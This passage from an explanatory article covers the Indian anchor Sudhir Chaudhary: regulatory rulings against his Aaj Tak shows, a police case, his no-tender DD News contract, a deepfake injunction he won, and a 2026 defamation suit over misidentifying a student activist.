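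The only fine among the six decisions followed a complaint by Utkarsh Mishra about an episode of 26 June 2023 on Barack Obama. During Prime Minister Narendra Modi's state visit to the United States, Obama had told CNN that India could pull apart if it failed to protect its ethnic minorities. Chaudhary asked who in India talked about the country's disintegration. He linked Obama's remark to "Pakistani supporters", to "Khalistanis", who want a separate Sikh state, and to the "tukde tukde gang", a term of abuse for people accused of wanting to break up India.

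NBDSA's chairperson, the retired Supreme Court judge A.K. Sikri, said Chaudhary had been free to report or criticise Obama's statement. But he said that by "bringing in a totally unconnected narrative", Chaudhary had broken the rule that anchors must be impartial, objective and neutral, according to Newslaundry's *Rs 75,000 fine for Aaj Tak over Sudhir Chaudhary’s ‘tukde tukde’ jibe* (2024). The authority fined Aaj Tak Rs 75,000, about 900 dollars at the time, and told it to cut the offending parts of the video or take it down. The sum was trivial for a national channel, but fines were unusual. Newslaundry (2025) counted 12 from 416 complaints over five years.

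The latest decision came more than a year after Chaudhary had left Aaj Tak. On 29 November 2024 he had presented an episode on the supposed Hindu origins of several Muslim monuments, which included the claim that the Taj Mahal was once a temple. Ghorpade complained again, and NBDSA at first closed the case because Chaudhary had cited books and a report by the Archaeological Survey of India (ASI), the government body that looks after monuments. Ghorpade asked for a review, pointing out that the ASI itself had said the Taj Mahal was a tomb and did not stand on a temple.

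Aaj Tak said the episode was a documentary-style account of other people's claims and did not endorse them (Jennath 2026, *'Broadcast Fell Short Of Neutrality & Impartiality'*). This time NBDSA noted that the programme had used the ASI's findings on the Qutub Minar but left out its findings on the Taj Mahal. It said the question was whether the programme had presented any opposing view "at all". On 28 May 2026 it ordered Aaj Tak to edit the Taj Mahal passage but imposed no fine (Chatterjee, *Not neutral reporting*). MediaNews4U (2026) reported instead that NBDSA had upheld its earlier finding of no violation. That may be true of the rest of the episode, but NBDSA clearly criticises the Taj Mahal passage in the part of the order Jennath quotes.

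None of these penalties applied to Chaudhary himself. Aaj Tak has ties to the regulator. Purie sits on the board of NBDSA's parent association, according to NBDA's *18th Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). An editor from Aaj Tak's parent company was a member of the authority but withdrew from the Ram Navami and Gandhi cases. The decision on the garba episode took a year, and the final one on the Taj Mahal took eighteen months.

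### The police case in Karnataka

Chaudhary's broadcast on 11 September 2023 led to a criminal case. He discussed Swavalambi Sarathi, a scheme in the Congress-governed southern state of Karnataka. Under the scheme, a state corporation for religious minorities paid half the price of a commercial vehicle, up to Rs 3 lakh. Chaudhary called this appeasement of minorities and said, "This scheme is not for Hindus."

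Chaudhary's claim that the scheme excluded Hindus as such was misleading. Two other programmes offered the same subsidy, one to the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (historically disadvantaged groups with special legal protection) and one to the "backward classes", another official category. Many Hindus belong to these groups. The state budget that July had mentioned all three programmes, according to Newslaundry's *‘Deliberate and malicious’ misinformation* (2023). Chaudhary could have asked instead whether the three programmes left out other Hindus who needed help.

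An official of the minorities corporation complained, and on 12 September the police registered an FIR. It cited penal code sections on promoting enmity between religious groups and making statements that cause public mischief. It also named Aaj Tak's chief editor, according to Scroll's *Aaj Tak’s Sudhir Chaudhary booked*. Chaudhary tweeted, "The answer to my question is FIR?", as translated by South First (2023). He said he had only asked why the scheme did not include Hindus, and that he was ready to fight in court. NDTV (2023) reported that the BJP member of parliament Tejasvi Surya called the case a "witch-hunt" and an assault on press freedom.

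Chaudhary and Aaj Tak asked the Karnataka High Court to quash the FIR. On 15 September, Justice Hemant Chandangoudar told the police not to take coercive action against Chaudhary, but said there was a prima facie case that they should investigate (SCC Online, 2023). This meant that the accusation seemed strong enough at first sight to justify an inquiry, not that the judge believed it. Udayavani's *Karnataka HC says no arrest of Aaj Tak Consulting Editor Sudhir Chaudhary* (2023) reported that the court saw no need to question him in custody while his petition was pending, but did not grant the stay he wanted.

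Chaudhary's lawyer, Uday Holla, later argued that the broadcast had merely pointed out a change. The budget had promised the subsidy to minorities and to the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, he said, but the final scheme covered only minorities. The court answered that Chaudhary had explained this only in a later broadcast, after first saying that Hindus were excluded. "Role of media is to provide information. But this is not the way," the judge remarked, according to LatestLaws. In an order apparently from 2025, Justice J.M. Khazi gave the petitioners a "last chance" to argue their case on 13 October. If their lawyer failed to proceed that day, the court would dismiss the petition and the FIR would stand. The charges, which carry up to three years in prison, had not gone to trial at that point.

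### Sana, and the end of the run

At the end of March 2023, *Black and White* added a computer-generated newsreader, Sana, as a second presenter. Purie had unveiled Sana that month at the India Today Conclave, the group's annual conference, as its first "bot AI collaborative anchor". BW Marketing World announced Sana as Chaudhary's co-host and quoted Purie describing Sana as "bright, gorgeous, ageless, tireless", able to speak several languages and "totally under my control". Most of these qualities benefit an employer rather than viewers. Another advantage, which Purie did not mention, is that Sana cannot leave for a rival channel, as Chaudhary had left Zee a year earlier.

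Chaudhary presented his last *Black and White* on 4 April 2025 before moving to DD News. Aaj Tak kept the title and the 9 pm slot. According to BestMediaInfo's *Aaj Tak fields Anjana Om Kashyap, her AI clone*, the channel spent a weekend running trailers that added red to the black and white and promised "a show the world has not yet seen". It then named Kashyap as his successor, alongside an AI clone of her. Kashyap had started out at Doordarshan, the broadcaster Chaudhary was joining, and had worked at Aaj Tak since 2012. She was already its managing editor, whereas Chaudhary had been a star hired from outside.

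## How did Chaudhary move to the public broadcaster, and what has followed?

On 15 May 2025 Chaudhary began presenting *Decode* on DD News, a channel of the public broadcaster Prasar Bharati. A 1990 law made Prasar Bharati autonomous, but the government still has strong control over it. According to State Media Monitor's July 2025 profile *Prasar Bharati*, the President of India appoints ten of the broadcaster's 15 board members, and the government can issue binding directions on grounds such as public order. Most of its money is public, including about Rs 2,480 crore that the government budgeted for 2025–26. Chaudhary's pay, which had been a matter for private owners at Zee and Aaj Tak, became a political question at DD News.

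### A contract without a tender

Much of the detail about the hiring comes from an internal memo of 11 March 2025, which officials wrote to get the board's approval. According to Newslaundry's *Cost over Rs 15 cr, legal objections*, the board had already agreed to engage two leading anchors and a production agency, hoping for a "strategic leap" at DD News. A committee under board member Ashok Tandon then chose just one anchor for the time being, picking Chaudhary for his "proven credibility, TRP track records and strong social media presence". It avoided the usual tender because it thought leading market players might not take part.

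Officials relied on two grounds in Rule 194 of the government's General Financial Rules, which lets a public body nominate a consultant without competition in certain cases. The first applies when the work needs proprietary techniques or only one consultant has the expertise. The second covers special circumstances in which choosing a single consultant serves the department's overall interest, provided that officials record a full justification and get approval first.

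The claim to unique expertise is hard to accept, because the board had wanted two anchors and so evidently thought more than one person could do the job. The special-circumstances ground fits better, since a star with a good job elsewhere may well refuse to compete publicly for another. But the committee was guessing how the market would respond, and a tender would have tested that guess. A tender would also have given Prasar Bharati rival bids to compare with Chaudhary's price. Instead, officials compared his price with a government-approved rate from 2012.

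A negotiating committee met five times between 6 and 20 February 2025 with Essprit Productions, a company less than a year old whose directors were Chaudhary and Rattan Lal. The committee's first chair, L Madhu Nag of All India Radio, had stepped aside, citing more than a decade away from television news production. Under a new chair, Ved Prakash, the committee and Essprit agreed on Rs 15 crore (about 1.7 million dollars) a year plus tax.

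### What the draft offered

For that fee, Essprit was to make a one-hour programme five days a week, or 260 episodes a year, at about Rs 5.8 lakh an episode. The approved rate would have allowed Rs 11 lakh an episode, or Rs 28.6 crore a year, so the fee was little more than half the maximum.

On top of the fee, DD News was to provide the studios and equipment, and business-class flights and five-star hotels for Chaudhary when the programme travelled. It also invited bids for renovation work worth about Rs 9.25 lakh on the tenth floor of its office. Comparing the fee with the ceiling is fair only if the approved rate assumes similar help from the broadcaster.

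The draft also included a 10 percent annual rise. If that applied, the second year cost Rs 16.5 crore, or about Rs 6.3 lakh an episode.

Prasar Bharati's legal section objected that several clauses departed from the broadcaster's 2024 Content Sourcing Policy. The policy provides for payment in instalments, with any advance settled at the end, but the draft gave Essprit a monthly fee. The draft also required six months' notice instead of the policy's one. At the first-year fee, six months' notice is worth Rs 7.5 crore, so ending the programme early could have been expensive. BestMediaInfo's clause-by-clause summary of the draft, *Prasar Bharati-Sudhir Chaudhary contract is a win-win*, also mentions a three-month buyout option, which would presumably halve the cost.

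Under other clauses, DD News would own the copyright and Essprit would get a royalty-free licence to use the material. The two would negotiate a separate agreement on marketing and sales. Essprit could also credit wardrobe suppliers on screen. According to Newslaundry, the lawyers said that all departures from the policy needed the management committee's approval, which the committee gave.

These were draft terms, and Newslaundry could not confirm that the board had approved them. exchange4media's *Prasar Bharati signs mega deal with Sudhir Chaudhary to revive Doordarshan* (2025) had reported a signed deal on 9 March, citing unnamed sources at the broadcaster. That was two days before the memo's date, so the deal may have been negotiated but not yet final when the report appeared.

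Kumar's *Sudhir Chaudhary inks deal for DD News show* also relied on unnamed sources for the signing. A senior official told Kumar that a third party would bear the programme's costs. That is hard to reconcile with a draft in which DD News paid Essprit every month, unless the official meant that sponsors would pay. The programme went on air, so some agreement must have followed, but its final terms may differ from the draft.

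### The dispute over the deal

The case for hiring Chaudhary was mainly commercial. Doordarshan had lost ground to private networks, and exchange4media called him the "ideal choice" to restore its reach and influence. BestMediaInfo argued that the programme would raise DD News's market share at a competitive price, and that Chaudhary's investment of time and money would make it more accountable. Both reports almost assumed that the audience would grow. But Zee News and Aaj Tak already had large audiences when Chaudhary joined them, so his ratings there could not show how many viewers would follow him to a much weaker channel.

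Some DD News staff told Kumar that the deal would help revive the channel, while others feared it put too much power in one person's hands. "If Sudhir asks for even a room, he will be given a floor," a senior employee said.

On 25 March Sagarika Ghose, a former journalist and member of the opposition Trinamool Congress, raised the contract in the upper house of parliament. She did not name Chaudhary. NewsDrum reported that she said India deserved a world-class public broadcaster and objected to a lucrative contract for someone who used "deeply divisive, incendiary, and hate-mongering language on television".

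Ghose's objection to Chaudhary's language had some basis, because the private channels' regulator had already repeatedly faulted his programmes for their treatment of Muslims. The selection committee cited his "credibility" among its reasons, but those rulings do not appear in the published account of them. A low price would not resolve her objection either, because she was asking whether a public broadcaster should employ such a presenter at all.

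Prasar Bharati went to the police after the journalist Swati Chaturvedi posted screenshots of the memo on X. A DD News director asked the Tilak Marg police station in Delhi to open a case and find out who had leaked the "confidential agenda note", possibly through WhatsApp from inside the organisation. The complaint in effect confirmed that the memo was genuine.

On 29 March Chaturvedi published the complaint and said that the police had asked for her source and that she would never reveal it. She described it as a complaint against her. The passage NewsDrum quotes is aimed at the person who leaked the note, but DD News had submitted her screenshots as evidence. According to NewsDrum, the note had been on WhatsApp long before she posted it, and the fee had been public for weeks. Saket Gokhale, another Trinamool member of parliament, said he would ask the parliamentary committee on information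 technology to summon Prasar Bharati. It is unclear whether the committee summoned the broadcaster or whether the police traced the leak.

### *Decode* and its audience

Chaudhary does not appear to be officially the editor-in-chief of DD News, though some outlets call him that, including exchange4media, in a June 2025 birthday profile, and the legal news site LiveLaw. Before the programme started, a top Prasar Bharati official denied to Kumar that Chaudhary would work there full time, and the reported draft covers only the making of one programme. In court papers from October 2025, Chaudhary's own lawyers said he had joined Prasar Bharati "as a news anchor". An agency report in Deccan Herald that month called him only a "senior journalist". The title matters because an editor-in-chief would be responsible for the whole channel, as Chaudhary was at Zee News.

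Like his earlier programmes, *Decode* has a weekday prime-time slot and a single named presenter. Its first episode passed one million views on YouTube within 24 hours, according to exchange4media's *Sudhir Chaudhary turns 53* (2025). Much of his online following seems to have moved with him, as it had when he joined Aaj Tak.

The profile adds that *Decode* brought in nearly 50 percent of DD News's digital traffic in May 2025, but does not say who supplied the figure. The programme was on air for only 12 weekdays that month, so the share is remarkable if it covers all of May. Neither number is a television rating, although ratings were one of the reasons for hiring him. It is unclear whether Prasar Bharati has formally renewed the contract, but *Decode* was still running in the summer of 2026, more than a year after its launch.

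Critics had accused DD News of favouring the government long before Chaudhary arrived. A State Media Monitor profile reports that journalists and media observers interviewed between February 2023 and July 2025 described persistent partisan bias at the channel. The Media and Journalism Research Center, which publishes the profile, also reviewed news from 15 Indian outlets, including Prasar Bharati, between November 2023 and April 2024 and found recurring censorship of opposition figures. That review ended a year before *Decode* began and describes a pattern across the outlets, so it cannot show whether Chaudhary changed the channel's balance. The profile also quotes an earlier study that accused successive governments of using the broadcaster for publicity, so the problem predates BJP rule.

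### The deepfake case

In September 2025 Chaudhary learned that accounts on YouTube and Meta's platforms were posting videos in which he appeared to comment on politically sensitive subjects. He said he had never made the statements and that the videos were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of a real person. Some combined his face and voice with new backgrounds. People were calling him to ask whether the statements were real, and several of the accounts had quickly gained large audiences.

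He sued in the Delhi High Court to protect his personality rights, the right to control the commercial use of one's name, image and voice. His lawyer, Rajshekhar Rao, also argued that an AI model trained on the fakes might repeat their falsehoods about Chaudhary, since YouTube lets people who upload videos offer them for AI training.

On 10 October 2025, Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora of the Delhi High Court granted an interim injunction in *Mr Sudhir Chaudhary versus Meta Platforms Inc & Ors* (2025). It barred 13 defendants and any unknown imitators from exploiting Chaudhary's name, likeness, image or voice and from passing off their content as his. The identifiable YouTube channels had 48 hours to remove the listed videos. If they failed to, Google had to remove them within 72 hours. For the other accounts, Google or Meta had to remove the videos within 48 hours.

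Chaudhary could also ask the two companies to take down similar material he found later. If they had doubts about a request, they had to tell him within 24 hours, and he could then return to court. The judge gave holders of genuine accounts a way to challenge a wrongful block.

The judge found only a prima facie case, relying on Chaudhary's sworn statement that the videos were fake. The people behind the accounts had not yet given their side. Such orders were becoming common. *Delhi High Court Protects Personality Rights Of Journalist Sudhir Chaudhary* (Thapliyal, 2025) listed recent ones for several film stars and for the spiritual leader Sri Sri Ravi Shankar. The injunction was to last until the next hearing, on 30 March 2026, and it is unclear what happened then.

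### The protests of 2026

In the summer of 2026, protesters angry about leaked exam papers and falling standards in education gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site. One group behind the protest called itself the Cockroach Janta Party. Sonam Wangchuk, an activist from Ladakh, went on hunger strike there to demand that the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resign over a leak of the medical college entrance exam. By 15 July he had fasted for 17 days and lost about 8.5 kg.

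Chaudhary wrote on X on 14 July that nobody wanted Wangchuk to die. He said Abhijeet Dipke, another activist, was the person who could save Wangchuk, and should persuade him to stop fasting and take him to hospital. He added that if Dipke wanted to make a point, he could fast himself. Dipke answered, "Not everyone can be controlled the way the govt controls you, Tihari ji." The nickname refers to Tihar Jail, where Chaudhary spent part of his custody in 2012.

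Newslaundry's *Sudhir Chaudhary’s heart bleeds for Sonam Wangchuk* (2026) criticised him for blaming an activist and sparing the government, less than a year after he made "wild allegations" against Wangchuk himself. Newslaundry has criticised Chaudhary for years, but his own words support it on this point. Wangchuk's health was a proper concern, and asking a fellow protester to intervene was not unreasonable. But Wangchuk had addressed his demand to the minister, whom Chaudhary's post did not mention. Chaudhary is not known to have replied to the article, and he repeated and extended his argument on his prime-time programme.

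A second article, Newslaundry's *Ghar se salon tak* (2026), accused television news of lecturing protesters on their language while ignoring the rape threats some of them received. It mentioned Chaudhary's "morality lessons", but the two reports it singled out as typical came from CNN-News18, so it is better evidence about the coverage in general than about *Decode*.

### Vijay Sherawat's suit

The most serious complaint about *Decode* concerns a possible case of mistaken identity. Vijay Sherawat, a 20-year-old activist preparing for the civil service exam, says an episode showed his picture and named him as the man who had shouted at the protest that Parliament would be torn down and India turned into Nepal. Protesters in Nepal had set fire to the parliament building and brought down the government in September 2025, so attributing the words to him amounted to accusing him of calling for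 an uprising.

LiveLaw's *Student Activist Sues Sudhir Chaudhary Over Allegedly Defamatory News Broadcast* dates the episode to 27 July 2026, while Jha's *Delhi HC summons Sudhir Chaudhary, DD News in defamation suit* dates it to 27 August. Jha also reports that Sherawat posted a clarification on Instagram on 31 July, so the July date must be right if the rest of that report is accurate.

Like Chaudhary in his complaint to the same court a year earlier, Sherawat says a video attributed to him words he never spoke. He says the speaker was an unidentified man at another event who looks different from him. He accuses the programme of checking nothing, giving him no chance to respond and using a low-quality copy of the footage in which viewers could not tell the two men apart.

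Within hours, according to the suit, users of X and Instagram were sharing the clip and threatening to shoot Sherawat, behead him or break his limbs. One asked for his home address. Sherawat had about 4,224 followers to whom he could deny the story. The suit cites the broadcast's claimed 1.4 billion digital views. That is close to the population of India, so it must be a running total that counts many people repeatedly, but the broadcast still reached far more people than he could.

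NBDSA does not cover DD News. Sherawat sued Chaudhary, Essprit and Prasar Bharati for Rs 5 crore in damages and asked the court for an order to stop them repeating the allegation. On 7 September Justice Subramonium Prasad issued summonses to all three and told them to be ready to argue about the interim order on 22 September.

That day Chaudhary told the court, now under Justice Tushar Rao Gedela, that he had removed the posts about Sherawat from social media. Jha (2026), in *Sudhir Chaudhary tells Delhi High Court he has removed posts*, and Thapliyal (2026), in *Removed Posts Misidentifying Student Activist During CJP Protest*, both describe the posts as "misidentifying" Sherawat. Chaudhary conceded the central point of the suit if he used that word himself, but if the reporters chose it, he may only have taken the posts down while the case continues. Removing them does not resolve the claim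 that nobody checked the footage before the broadcast, or the demand for damages. No ruling on either is known as of early December 2026.
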